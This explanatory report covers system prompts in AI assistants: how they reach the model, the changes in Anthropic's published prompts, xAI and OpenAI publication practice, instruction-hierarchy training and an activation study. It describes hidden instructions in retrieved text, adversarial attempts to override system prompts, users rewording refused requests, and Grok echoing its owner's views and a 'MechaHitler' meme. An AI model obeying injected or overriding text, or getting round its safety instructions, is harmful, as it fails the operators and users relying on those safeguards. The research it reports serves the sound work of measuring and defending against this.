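# System prompts in deployed AI assistants: how much behavior they control and what publishing them reveals

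## What a system prompt is and how it reaches the model

A system prompt is a set of instructions that a company places before the user's first message in every conversation with its AI assistant. Users of Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini usually do not see it. It may give the assistant a name, today's date, a preferred tone and length of reply, and rules about what to decline. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (2026), a study of leaked prompts from 62 companies, describes the system prompt as a product team's main way of controlling its model. A company can rewrite the prompt in an afternoon without changing the model itself.

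### Training, and what comes after it

An assistant of this kind runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers build the model in two stages. In the first, pretraining, software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model predicts well how a passage continues. For Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, the passages came from the public internet, public and private datasets, and the output of other models, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report that accompanies the model. A pretrained model is a poor assistant because it may follow a question with five more like it instead of an answer. In the second stage, post-training, the developer trains the model further on conversations and on judgments of its replies, so that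 it answers questions, refuses some requests and keeps to a certain manner. Anthropic uses this stage to train Claude toward the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution.

In this report, a trained disposition is a tendency that training has stored in the model's weights. It is present whatever the system prompt contains, although a prompt may keep it from showing in a particular reply.

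Ordinary use of the product does not change the model's weights. Each time the user sends a message, the product's software assembles one long text, called the context, and sends it to the model, which produces a reply and retains nothing. For the next message, the software sends the whole context again with the new text added. Any instruction that enters the context while the product runs, in the system prompt or further down, is a deployment-time instruction. Filters outside the model, which can block or redirect a message, are a third source of behavior and are not covered here.

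### What a product sends with each request

Software sends requests to a model through an API (application programming interface), which returns the model's replies. The request includes the system prompt, but its place in the request differs between companies. Real Python's reference entry *system prompt* explains that some interfaces take the prompt as the first message of the conversation, under a special role that OpenAI now labels "developer", while others have a separate field for it. Anthropic's developer page *Mid-conversation system messages* lists the order in its own API as tool definitions, then the system prompt, then the messages.

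A tool definition is text that describes a tool, such as a web search or a file editor, and the form in which the model must request it. To search the web, the model writes a request in that form, and the product's software runs the search and adds the results to the context for the model's next step.

Products often assemble the system prompt from blocks. Simon Willison, a programmer who tracks these prompts, asked Claude Fable 5.1 about a rule missing from the prompt Anthropic had published (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026). The model replied that a core prompt comes first, followed by blocks for whichever features are switched on in the session, such as memory, search and file creation. A model's account of its own context can be wrong, but this one fits earlier evidence. Willison had found the same arrangement in a leaked copy, where the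 instructions for the search tool alone ran to 6,471 tokens (*Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, 2025).

Coding agents, which write and run programs for a user, can assemble their system prompts at runtime. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes one such agent, OPENDEV. It loads only the sections whose conditions are met, in order of priority, and combines them with a core text on the agent's role and a description of the current environment. It uses a separate, minimal prompt for the phase in which the model thinks before acting. A product may therefore have several system prompts, and two users of the same assistant may get different ones. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that the prompt in the Claude apps also varies with whether web search is on.

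Memory features work by adding text to the model's context, because the model retains nothing between requests. The text may be notes that software has drawn from earlier chats or preferences that the user has typed into a settings page. The Claude apps offer both.

Retrieved documents, such as web pages, uploaded contracts and program output, enter the context in much the same way. Anyone may have written this text, including someone who has hidden instructions in it. Anthropic therefore warns developers to keep it out of system messages, where the model would treat it as coming from the business that runs the product.

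Products can also add instructions after the conversation has begun. The Claude Opus 5 prompt, reproduced in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), lists six kinds of reminder or warning that the company may send when a classifier (a program that sorts messages) fires or some other condition holds. In long conversations, Anthropic attaches one of these to the user's message to help the model keep following instructions that are by then far back in the context. Developers who use Anthropic's API can similarly insert a new system message partway through, for instance to state that the user has changed a setting or that the token budget is running low.

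The rest of the context holds the user's messages and the model's earlier replies. In a long session, this conversation can become longer than everything before it. OPENDEV compacts the context when it nears its limit.

Three parties write most of this text. The developer is the company that trained the model. An operator is a business that builds a product on another company's model and writes its own system prompt, as a bank might for a customer-service assistant. The user writes the messages and any preferences. Anthropic is both developer and operator in its Claude apps, since it trains the model and writes the system prompt. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (Neumann, Pi and Singh, 2026) points to products that can blur the line between operator and user, such as OpenAI's custom GPTs, in which users write a system prompt beneath instructions they can neither read nor change. When instructions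 from different parties conflict, the model applies an order of precedence it learned in training. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls this order the Chain of Command.

### The same question, sent twice

Suppose that in early December a programmer asks a model, through the API, whether it is too late to get a flu shot this year. The request includes no system prompt or tools, so the context contains only the question. The reply has four paragraphs with headings. It explains that flu in the northern hemisphere usually peaks in winter, that protection takes about two weeks to build up, and that a shot is worth having while the virus is still going around. It does not say whether it is too late, because the context does not include the date.

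A second person types the same question into a consumer app that runs on the same model. The app's system prompt gives the date as December 5 and includes instructions to keep replies to at most three sentences and to mention a pharmacist in any answer about medicines or vaccines. The model replies that early December is not too late, that the shot needs about two weeks to work, and that a pharmacist can usually give it.

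The medical knowledge is the same in both replies and comes from training. The date can only have come from the context, and the brevity very likely comes from the prompt. The recommendation to consult a pharmacist could come from an instruction in the prompt, but a model may well recommend one without it. Someone who reads only the second reply cannot tell whether the instruction made a difference. Testing this would require removing the instruction and repeating the question many times, since a model's replies vary from run to run.

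Anthropic's system prompt for its apps includes which model is in use. When Willison asked Claude Opus 4 "what model are you?" through the API, without that prompt, the reply named Claude and Anthropic but gave no version.

Anthropic makes the comparison on a larger scale before it releases a model. It ran its safety tests on Opus 5 once through the API without a system prompt and once in the setting of claude.ai, its consumer app, with a near-final version of the app's prompt. In one set of tests, another model played a user who talks about suicide or self-harm over several messages. Opus 5 responded appropriately throughout in 69% of these conversations without the prompt and in 90% with it (each ±9 points). The share of harmless requests that it refused also rose, from 0.09% to 0.47%. Anthropic credits the prompt's safety instructions with the better handling of harmful requests. That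 is probably mostly right, but some of the gap may come from thinking, an option that lets Opus 5 work through a problem in writing before it replies. The API figures combine runs with thinking on and off, while claude.ai always has it on. Anthropic left out the monitoring that it adds in production, so that cannot explain the difference.

### Why companies use prompts, and what they cost

The most obvious advantage of a system prompt is speed. An edit to a prompt takes effect at once, whereas retraining a model or shipping new code takes time, as Neumann and colleagues observe. Anthropic has published three dated prompts for Opus 5, from July 24, October 30 and November 9, 2026. The October version has a section on doses of children's medicines that the July version lacks. If new wording has bad effects, the company can restore the old text, which is much simpler than removing a learned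 behavior from the model's weights.

The same model can also behave differently in different products, such as a bank's assistant and a homework helper. But a correction in one product's prompt does not affect the others. When Anthropic tested Opus 5, it found the model too ready to accept an innocent explanation for questions about how adults groom children. It addressed this in claude.ai's system prompt. Operators who use the model through the API do not get that text, and Anthropic encourages them to add comparable safeguards if their users may include children or people with bad intentions.

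A system prompt costs money on every request because the model has to process it each time. The July prompt for Opus 5, which Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives in full, is about 22,000 characters long, or some 5,500 tokens at roughly four characters per token. Pulse 2.0's *Anthropic Launches Claude Opus 5* reports a price of $5 per million input tokens. At that price, an operator with a prompt of this length would pay a little under three cents for it per request, or about $27,500 per million requests, before counting tool definitions or the conversation.

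Caching lowers the cost. The provider keeps a processed copy of the start of the context and reuses it as long as that text stays exactly the same. Adding a sentence to the system prompt makes the copy useless for everything after that sentence. This affects how companies write prompts. In the Fable 5.1 prompt, the placeholder for the current date is a few lines from the end, and Willison thinks caching is the reason.

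The other drawback is that models follow prompts imperfectly. Willison gave Claude Sonnet 4 a version of an old riddle altered to say outright that the surgeon is the boy's father. Both in the app and through the API, the model answered that the boy must have two fathers. It made the same error after Willison added an instruction, taken from an earlier Claude model's prompt, to quote every premise of a puzzle before answering. One riddle is thin evidence, but the prompts contain signs of the same problem. O'Reilly's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* notes that Claude's prompt repeatedly tells the model not to search for things it already knows, and infers that the habit was hard to get rid of. One note would presumably have been enough if the model had reliably followed it.

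Adding more text to a system prompt can make a model's behavior worse. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* reports that irrelevant instructions dilute the ones that matter and make an agent's behavior noisier, so OPENDEV leaves out sections that do not apply. Models also tend to bring up whatever is in the prompt, since it is often far longer than the user's first message. Willison sees an example in the Claude 4 prompt, where Anthropic stated the result of the 2024 US presidential election and then had to tell the model not to mention it unless it was relevant.

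Users see only the finished reply, which mixes the effects of training and the system prompt. Neumann and colleagues warn that users may attribute to the model's character something a product team recently wrote into the prompt. The opposite mistake, attributing to the prompt something that came from training, is just as possible. How much of an assistant's behavior comes from its prompt, and how much from its training? And when a company publishes the prompt, what does that reveal about the assistant people actually use?

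## The prompts that companies publish

Among the large AI companies, Anthropic has kept the fullest public record of its system prompts. It opened its archive on August 26, 2024, with the prompts for Claude 3 Haiku, Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Willison's *Anthropic Release Notes* (2024) notes that all three are dated July 12, 2024. Alex Albert of Anthropic announced on X that the company would log changes to the default prompts of claude.ai and the mobile apps. He did not explain the decision, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic reveals system prompts that guide its Claude AI models’ behavior*.

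The earliest prompts are very short. The one for Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest of the three models, has seven sentences. It gives the model's name, the current date and the month its knowledge ends, and instructs the model to answer simple questions concisely and hard ones thoroughly. It also covers the kinds of task the model helps with and how to format code, and instructs the model not to bring up the prompt without reason. The July 2026 prompt for Opus 5 is about thirty times as long.

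For two years the archive was a single page. By September 2026 Anthropic had given each model its own page, with a dated text for each revision. The company also revises the prompts of older models. Willison found that it updated the Opus 4 prompt twice, and the page for Opus 4.7, a model from April 2026, has further texts dated October 30 and November 9. The archive covers only the core prompt of the Claude apps and leaves out Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and Claude Cowork, its agent for office work. In autumn 2026 Anthropic added a notice that the pages give one version of the prompt, used in some chats with web search off, and that other chats use versions it does not publish.

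### What the lines are for

Some lines supply facts that the model could not have learned in training. A model has little or no information about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data effectively ends. In October 2025, Anthropic's prompts for Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, whose reliable knowledge ended in January 2025, included the sentence "Donald Trump is the current president of the United States". Anthropic told Haiku 4.5 to neither confirm nor deny other recent events and to suggest turning on web search, but told Sonnet 4.5 to search for them without asking permission.

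A longer note of this kind is about Anthropic's own products. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, its most capable models at the time, on June 9, 2026. It suspended access to both on June 12 to comply with export controls from the US Department of Commerce, and restored access on July 1, the day after the Department lifted them. Opus 5's reliable knowledge stops at the end of May, so its July 24 prompt lists these dates and adds that "Claude knows about them only from this notice". Anthropic instructs the model to confirm the suspension if asked, to give no opinion on the export controls, and to check for newer information when it can search. Willison (2026) says the notice is meant to keep Claude from answering incorrectly about the episode. It was still in the prompt on November 9.

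Product information also goes out of date. In April 2026 the Opus 4.7 prompt described that model as Anthropic's "most advanced and intelligent". By November 9, Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026) described it as "from an earlier generation" and still available for people who preferred it. The prompts also list other Claude products, the names developers use to call each model, and the web addresses where the model should send questions about billing or message limits. The Opus 5 prompt has an extra section because Opus 5 sometimes answers in place of a Fable model when Fable's safeguards redirect a question. The section gives Opus 5 an explanation for users who may wonder why a different model replied.

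Small edits to this part of the prompt can be informative. On October 30, the Opus 5 prompt stated that Fable 5.1 had additional safety measures for biology, cybersecurity and research on language models. The November 9 version replaces Fable 5.1 with the newer Fable 5.2 and mentions only biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic may have dropped the third safeguard or merely shortened the description, and the page does not show which.

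Lines about tone and length change more often, and not always in the same direction. In October 2025, the prompt for Haiku 4.5 told it not to use bullet points in reports or explanations unless the user asked for a list. By July 2026, the prompt for Opus 5 allowed them whenever the content was complicated enough for them to help. An older prompt, for Claude 3.5 Haiku, forbids openings such as "I aim to be direct and honest". On November 19, 2025, Anthropic added a passage to the prompts of Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 saying that Claude need not apologize to rude users and "can insist on kindness and dignity" (quoted in Willison, 2025). The October 30 revision of Opus 5's prompt added "Claude writes plainly, the way a knowledgeable person would talk", followed by a list of mannerisms to avoid, including stock phrases and asides between dashes.

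The safety rules have grown the most. The archived prompts for Opus 3 and Haiku 3 contain no rules on weapons, malicious code, children or self-harm, so any caution those models showed on these subjects came from training or from filters outside the model. By October 2025 the prompts covered all of these except self-harm, and also included instructions for responding to someone who seems to be losing touch with reality. Another rule from this period requires Claude 3.5 Haiku to behave "as if it is completely face blind", so that it never names a person from a photograph.

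Anthropic has given a reason for some of the safety lines. According to its test report, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had become worse in some respects at handling conversations about suicide and self-harm, and had room for improvement on child safety. Anthropic says it largely dealt with both problems by updating the claude.ai system prompt.

The resulting instructions can be very specific. Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) prohibits the model from suggesting substitutes for self-harm that recreate its sensation or appearance, such as holding ice cubes or drawing red lines on the skin. It allows the model to describe overdose signs and dangerous interactions between illegal drugs, but not to give doses. For anything further, the model can refer the user to three harm-reduction websites. Willison ran a script over every earlier prompt in the archive and found that these were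 the first links to sites that Anthropic does not run.

Anthropic added rules on children's medicines to the Opus 5 prompt in October 2026. Under these rules, the model asks for the child's age and weight if the parent has given neither, looks for the product's label online and reports the dose printed there. If it cannot find the label, it "doesn't give a number from memory" and refers the parent to the packaging, a pharmacist or the child's doctor. The November prompt for Opus 4.7 has the same section.

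Anthropic's basic approach to contested topics has changed little since 2024. In the July 2024 prompt for Opus 3, the company asked the model to help people express widely held views "even if it personally disagrees", and then to discuss broader perspectives. In the 2026 prompts, it asks for the best case that a position's defenders would make, followed by opposing arguments. The detail about elections is new. On October 30, 2026, four days before the US midterms, Anthropic added a passage to the Opus 5 prompt requiring the same effort and tone for every politician and party. In the same passage, it instructed the model not to answer a question about voting by pointing to the candidate or party associated with the user's ideology or background.

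Ten days later Anthropic revised that passage to let the model help more. Under the November 9 text, Claude can organize each race around what the user cares about and "can name a candidate or position that aligns to their views". It still isn't allowed to name a party or fill out a ballot. Anthropic gives no reason for the change. The prompt it published for Opus 4.7 on the same day contains neither the passage on politicians nor the one on voting. Two people who ask the same question in the same app could therefore be treated differently depending on which model they picked.

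Anthropic added copyright rules to its published prompts later, with Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026. It tells the model not to reproduce song lyrics, poems or passages from books "in whole or in part", even when a user pastes in a song one line at a time and claims to have written it. Works first published before 1929 are exempt, but the model must rely on its own knowledge of the date. Another rule forbids pictures of known characters, logos and book covers, including pictures the model draws by writing code.

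Anthropic illustrates the rule with a parent who wants a birthday banner showing a fast blue hedgehog. In the example, the model names Sonic, declines to draw him, and offers a comet-tailed axolotl on a skateboard instead. Willison typed the parent's request into Fable 5.1 and got almost the same reply, including the axolotl. He tried it only once, but the axolotl probably came from Anthropic's example.

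Willison doubts that the timing of the lyrics rule was a coincidence. Days earlier, news had broken that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing Anthropic for training on databases of song lyrics. He guesses that the pictures are a separate matter, and that Fable may have become good enough at drawing in code for copying to matter. The lawsuit is a plausible reason for the lyrics rule, but the published Opus 5 prompt still had no such rule ten weeks later. A rule meant to limit legal risk would probably apply to both models, though Anthropic may have put the Opus 5 version in a block it does not publish.

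### From Claude Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

New models usually come with new prompts, and comparing the old and new prompts shows which behaviors the company was working on. Anthropic dates its Opus 4.6 prompt to February 5, 2026, and its Opus 4.7 prompt to April 16. To compare them, Willison had Claude Code split the archive into a file for each model and load the files into Git, a program that tracks versions of a text. He describes the differences in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7* (2026).

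The clearest case is a line that the Opus 4.7 prompt drops from the Opus 4.6 prompt, stating that Donald Trump was president and had taken office on January 20, 2025. Willison explains that without this line, Opus 4.6 would deny that Trump was president, because its knowledge ended too early and it had learned that he falsely claimed to have won the 2020 election. Opus 4.7 has reliable knowledge up to the end of January 2026, so it no longer needs the correction.

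Anthropic greatly expanded the rules on child safety. The prompts of October 2025 covered the subject in two sentences, one of which defined a minor. The Opus 4.7 prompt has a separate section with five rules. Under one, the model should refuse if it finds itself reinterpreting a request to make it acceptable. Another applies after a first refusal, when "all subsequent requests in the same conversation must be approached with extreme caution". This looks like a response to users who reword a request until it succeeds, although Anthropic has not explained it. The report on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two months later, shows that the company used prompt updates to fix weaknesses in child safety.

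The prompt also has a new rule on disordered eating. Earlier prompts included a general instruction not to encourage unhealthy approaches to food or exercise. Now, if a user shows signs of an eating disorder, the model must avoid specific numbers, targets and step-by-step plans for the rest of the conversation. The rule includes its rationale, which is that such details could encourage the disorder even when the advice is meant to help. The model may therefore respond differently to an otherwise harmless request for a calorie target because of something the user wrote ten messages earlier.

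Several of the edits concern how readily the model acts on a request. Under the heading "acting_vs_clarifying", Anthropic writes that someone who leaves out minor details usually wants "a reasonable attempt now, not to be interviewed first". The model should ask first only when it cannot answer at all, for example because the user forgot an attachment. If a tool could supply the missing detail, the model should use it. Once the model has started a task, it should finish it.

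In a related addition, Anthropic requires the model to search for a suitable tool before telling a user that it has no access to a calendar or to earlier chats. If a user asks it to post an update somewhere, it should likewise look for a way to do so before offering a draft to copy. Willison infers that the Claude apps had begun to use tool search, which keeps some tool definitions out of the context until the model looks for them. A model that sees only part of the list may wrongly tell a user that it lacks access.

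Opus 4.7 should also keep its answers "focused and concise" and its caveats brief, to avoid overwhelming the user. Another addition says the model should not try to keep someone talking when they are ready to end a conversation, which Willison reads as an attempt to make Claude less pushy. A further addition says that if someone demands a yes or no on a controversial question, the model may decline to give one and explain why. Willison connects this with a popular trick of forcing a one-word answer out of a chatbot and posting the screenshot.

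Anthropic removed two style rules, one telling Opus 4.6 to avoid describing actions between asterisks and one banning the words "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward". Willison presumes that the new model no longer had these habits. Later prompts fit that guess, since the word ban is absent from the November text for Opus 4.7 but appears in the prompts for Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. The remaining changes were routine. Anthropic renamed its developer platform and added its slide-making agent to the list of products.

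By November 9, Anthropic had removed the new section on clarifying questions from the Opus 4.7 prompt, leaving one clause about trying to address an ambiguous query before asking for details. The five child-safety rules and the rule on eating were still in place. Anthropic had also added material that was already in the July prompt for Opus 5, including a statement that the model should refuse only when helping would create "a concrete, specific risk of serious harm" and a longer passage on weapons that also covers conventional ones.

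### xAI's repository and OpenAI's Codex

xAI, which makes the Grok assistant, began publishing its prompts in May 2025, after an unauthorized edit had led Grok to make racially charged statements. It put them on GitHub, a site for sharing code that keeps a dated record of every edit. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), a survey of eight AI companies from that November, lists the contents. They include prompts for Grok 3 and Grok 4, for a feature that explains posts on X, and for the bot that replies to users there. The repository also has short texts that xAI inserts when other businesses use Grok through its API, a part of the context that Anthropic's archive does not cover. The license allows anyone to reuse the prompts, provided they release their own modified versions on the same terms.

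The repository could be more useful than a list of dated texts, because xAI sometimes gave the reason for an edit. Willison's *55 posts tagged "system-prompts"* covers two examples from July 2025. Users had found that when they asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it searched for what xAI or its owner, Elon Musk, had said on the subject. xAI acknowledged this and added a line beginning "Responses must stem from your independent analysis". It also acknowledged that Grok, when asked for its surname, had searched the web and picked up a meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, and later extended it with the words "even when asked". But xAI updated the repository by hand, and Willison found that it lacked some text that the company had blamed for Grok's behavior that month.

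xAI appears to have stopped updating it. At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page on an independent site that tracks GitHub projects, put the last edit six months earlier and rated the project inactive. In principle xAI might simply have left its prompts alone since late 2025. That would be surprising for a company that had edited them several times in a single month. Willison's description of Anthropic in April 2026 as the only major lab to publish the prompts of its chat products also suggests that he no longer counted xAI.

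OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, the other six companies in the Future of Life Institute's survey, published no system prompts for their leading models. Judging by Willison's remark, none of them had begun publishing prompts for a chat assistant by the following April. The European Union's code of practice for AI calls for signatories to include the system prompt in a report to regulators on each model, but it does not require them to publish the prompt.

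OpenAI does publish instructions for Codex, its coding agent. The version that runs in a programmer's terminal is open source, so anyone can read the text it sends to the model. In April 2026 Willison quoted from the base instructions for GPT-5.5, which include a rule against mentioning goblins and other creatures without good reason. Two days later OpenAI released a feature that keeps Codex working until it has reached a goal or used up its token budget. According to Willison, the feature works mostly through two files of instructions, which the software adds automatically at the end of a turn. Anthropic's archive, by contrast, names the reminders that the company may add during a chat but does not include their text.

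OpenAI did not publish the instructions behind ChatGPT's study mode when it introduced the feature in July 2025. It described them as the work of teachers, scientists and experts in pedagogy, but Willison had to extract the text from the model. Codex's prompts are probably public more because OpenAI released Codex as open source than because of a policy on prompts. Mistral, a French AI company, also released its coding agent Vibe as open source, in December 2025, and keeps the prompts in separate files that are easy to find.

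Anthropic does the opposite, publishing the prompt of its chat apps but keeping the code of Claude Code closed. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (July 2026) announced that the company had removed over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models. The archive does not include the instructions that Anthropic cut.

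## How models learn to follow a system prompt, and how firmly they follow it

A system prompt leaves the model's weights as they are and changes the probabilities of the possible replies. For each new token, the model takes the context so far and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software picks a token accordingly, appends it to the context and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is the product of these steps:

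P(reply | prompt, conversation) = P(token 1 | prompt, conversation) × P(token 2 | prompt, conversation, token 1) × …

The vertical bar means "given". A new system prompt changes what is to the right of the bar, which makes some replies more likely and others less likely. An instruction to answer in three sentences makes the reply more likely to stop after the third, but does not guarantee it. The effect ends when the prompt is removed, unless the developer uses context distillation, which trains the model to behave as if the prompt were still there.

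To a pretrained model, the system prompt and the user's message are both text to continue, so the system prompt has no built-in authority over the user. In most assistants, the software puts markers around each part of the context, and post-training teaches the model to treat the marked parts differently. Some models have no marker for the system prompt. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, note that the format of Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, has no separate system role and merges the system prompt into the user's message.

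### Training a model to rank instructions

In 2024, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI introduced the instruction hierarchy, which ranks the system message first, the user's message second and text returned by tools last. They trained a model to follow the higher-ranking instruction when two conflict. For example, if the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it, the model should refuse. OpenAI has since added a rank, as Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) explain in *IH-Challenge*. A system message from OpenAI now outranks a "developer message" from the operator, which outranks the user's message. Both the system message and the developer message are system prompts in the ordinary sense.

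Guo and colleagues, also at OpenAI, write the rule as an operation on sets. Let B₀ be all possible replies, and let Cᵢ be the replies that would satisfy the role at rank i. Going down the ranks:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if some reply is in both sets; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction whenever it is compatible with the ones above it. If an operator allows only English and a user asks for French, no reply can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the user's request. If the user asks for a short answer instead, the model should give a short answer in English.

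Guo and colleagues taught this rule with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several replies, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Each task starts with a high-ranking instruction that a few lines of Python can check, such as an order to include the word "kiwi". A second model then writes a conflicting message at a lower rank, tries it on the model in training, and revises it over a limited number of attempts. The conflicts get harder as the model in training improves. The underlying tasks stay easy so that a low score reflects a failure to rank the instructions correctly rather than a lack of skill.

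A model could do well on many such tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password, so the training set also includes harmless requests that look forbidden. Refusing one of these counts as a failure.

The training raised the average score of GPT-5-Mini, a small OpenAI model, from 84.1% to 94.1% on 16 tests of the hierarchy. When human testers tried to make it break its instructions, adapting their attempts to its replies, it resisted 88.2% of the time, up from 63.8%. It followed the operator over the user in 95% of conflicts, up from 83%, but its score on conflicts between OpenAI's instructions and the operator's stayed at 86%. With a safety policy in the system prompt, unsafe replies fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. The model did slightly worse in ordinary chats. Its win rate against o1, an older OpenAI model, fell from 71% to 66%, and its score on a measure of users' preferences fell from 0.46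 to 0.40.

Other groups have changed the training examples or the ranks. *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025) trains a model to reason about which instruction ranks higher before it does the task. Claude Sonnet 4 rewrote half of the user messages in that model's training data to contradict the system prompt. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) gives extra weight to examples with conflicting instructions and labels each one with the authority of the roles involved.

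*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses five ranks: the platform's rules, the operator's system prompt, the individual user's settings, the user's message, and data or tool output. This is closer to real products, where a user's saved preference may conflict with their latest message. But the number of pairs to put in order grows quickly, since k ranks have k(k − 1)/2 pairs, or ten for five ranks.

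All of these methods rank whole messages or sources. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that existing training ties each rank to a type of message, usually uses fewer than five ranks, and treats everything within one message as equal. It is unclear whether models trained this way can handle more ranks. In a system prompt of several thousand words, a line asking for brief answers may clash with one asking for safety information. The hierarchy does not settle which should win, so the company has to do so in the wording.

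Such training may also teach models superficial shortcuts instead of how to tell the roles apart. Balp-Straffon and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Wang and colleagues, which found that this often happened. High scores on examples that resemble the training data are therefore weak evidence that a model can distinguish the roles. Guo and colleagues partly address this concern by testing on tasks and attacks that they had kept out of training, where most scores also rose.

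### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI describes the order of priority it wants, called the chain of command, in the Model Spec, its public document on how its models should behave. It published the current version on October 29, 2026, and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The chain of command is now part of a section on faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them. Operators, whom OpenAI calls developers, direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both.

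The chain of command covers the Spec's own rules as well as the instructions in the context. In its March account of the approach, OpenAI explained that each has an authority level. A small set of hard rules, mostly prohibitions, binds both operators and users. The rest are defaults that people can override. A hard rule forbids helping a user build a bomb, but the model should generally roast a user who asks for it, because the rule against abuse is only a default. A system prompt has a lot of authority over tone, subject and format, but it cannot override the hard rules.

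The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec puts more weight on what people mean, and adds a subsection on how the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to judge their intentions. Still, the change seems to be one of degree. OpenAI (2025) already told the model to obey operators and users except in certain categories that call for refusal or a safer partial answer. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice.

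The Spec describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave. OpenAI has said that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text and that it is exploring new training methods, according to a Reuters report relayed by 凤凰网 in *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026). Researchers therefore have to measure how firmly a model follows its prompt.

### What a prompt changes inside the model

One approach is to look at the model's internal calculations. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) does this for 17 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters (also called weights). Each model passes text through a stack of layers, between 18 and 80 depending on the model. Each layer turns the numbers that represent a token, called activations, into new ones.

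Usama and Chang wrote 20 system prompts, four in each of five categories, and combined each one with the same 100 general questions. They compared every layer's activations with those from a run without a prompt, using a measure called centered kernel alignment (CKA):

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

X and Y are tables of activations from the two runs, with one row per token and each column shifted to average zero. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. CKA is 1 when the tokens relate to each other in the same way in both runs, even if the whole pattern is rotated or uniformly rescaled, and 0 when the patterns have nothing in common.

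The study counts a layer as altered if its CKA, averaged over the 100 questions, is below 0.95. Comparisons under identical prompts averaged 0.997, with a standard deviation of 0.003, so the threshold is well outside the noise, about 16 standard deviations below that average. Usama and Chang incorrectly give the distance as 300 standard deviations. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, but moving it between 0.90 and 0.99 barely changed the ranking of the models.

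The table gives the average share of altered layers in the 14 models with up to 14 billion parameters, and the standard deviation across models.

| Type of prompt | Example | Share of layers altered |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | "You are a grumpy old man who hates technology." | 50.3% ± 19.5 |
| Format | "Respond only in bullet points. Never use paragraphs." | 44.5% ± 14.2 |
| Domain | "You are a physics professor at MIT." | 26.2% ± 24.5 |
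| Safety | "Always prioritize user safety. If unsure, err on the side of caution." | 7.3% ± 9.2 |
| Minimal | "You are a helpful assistant." | 4.9% ± 9.7 |

Prompt length does not explain why persona prompts altered more layers than safety prompts, since the safety prompts were slightly longer on average. The gap also persisted in large models. In Llama-3.1-70B, persona prompts altered 81.5% of layers and safety prompts 9.1%. In Qwen-2.5-72B, the figures were 33.0% and 5.1%. The share of altered layers also depended heavily on model family. Averaged over all 20 prompts, it ranged from 3.6% in the smallest Qwen model to 68.8% in OLMo-2-7B. The largest Qwen model, which has far more parameters than OLMo-2-7B, averaged 20.1%.

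The categories overlap. Three of the four persona prompts also include an instruction about style, such as answering in iambic pentameter or writing only code. The domain prompts assign a professional identity without such an instruction, and they altered about half as many layers. The demand for an unusual kind of text may change the calculation more than the persona itself does. Usama and Chang also lean toward this explanation. Within the persona category, the Shakespearean actor prompt altered 61.2% of layers and the kindergarten teacher prompt altered 36.2%.

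They also checked whether the altered layers matter for the output. On ten coding questions, they overwrote the activations in the five most altered layers with those from a run without a prompt, then measured how much the share of output lines that looked like code changed. In 16 of the 17 models, the share changed more than when they overwrote the five least altered layers.

Usama and Chang also measured how little the wording of each model's answers overlapped between prompts. Across the 17 models, those with a larger share of altered layers tended to give more varied answers, with a rank correlation of 0.761. Because this result compares different models, it does not show that a persona prompt changes a given model's behavior more than a safety prompt does. Prompts can also have large effects when they alter few layers. They altered only 4.2% of layers in SmolLM2-1.7B, yet its answers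 scored 0.493 for variety, against 0.683 for OLMo-2-7B.

Usama and Chang conclude that models register safety instructions but do not act on them deeply, and suggest that this helps explain why users can get around them. A simple classifier could tell from the activations which category of prompt was in use, with at least 85% accuracy at every layer of the 14 smaller models. They also report that the prompt "You have no restrictions" altered the same layers as the restrictive prompts and by nearly the same amount, with a correlation of 0.997 between the two profiles.

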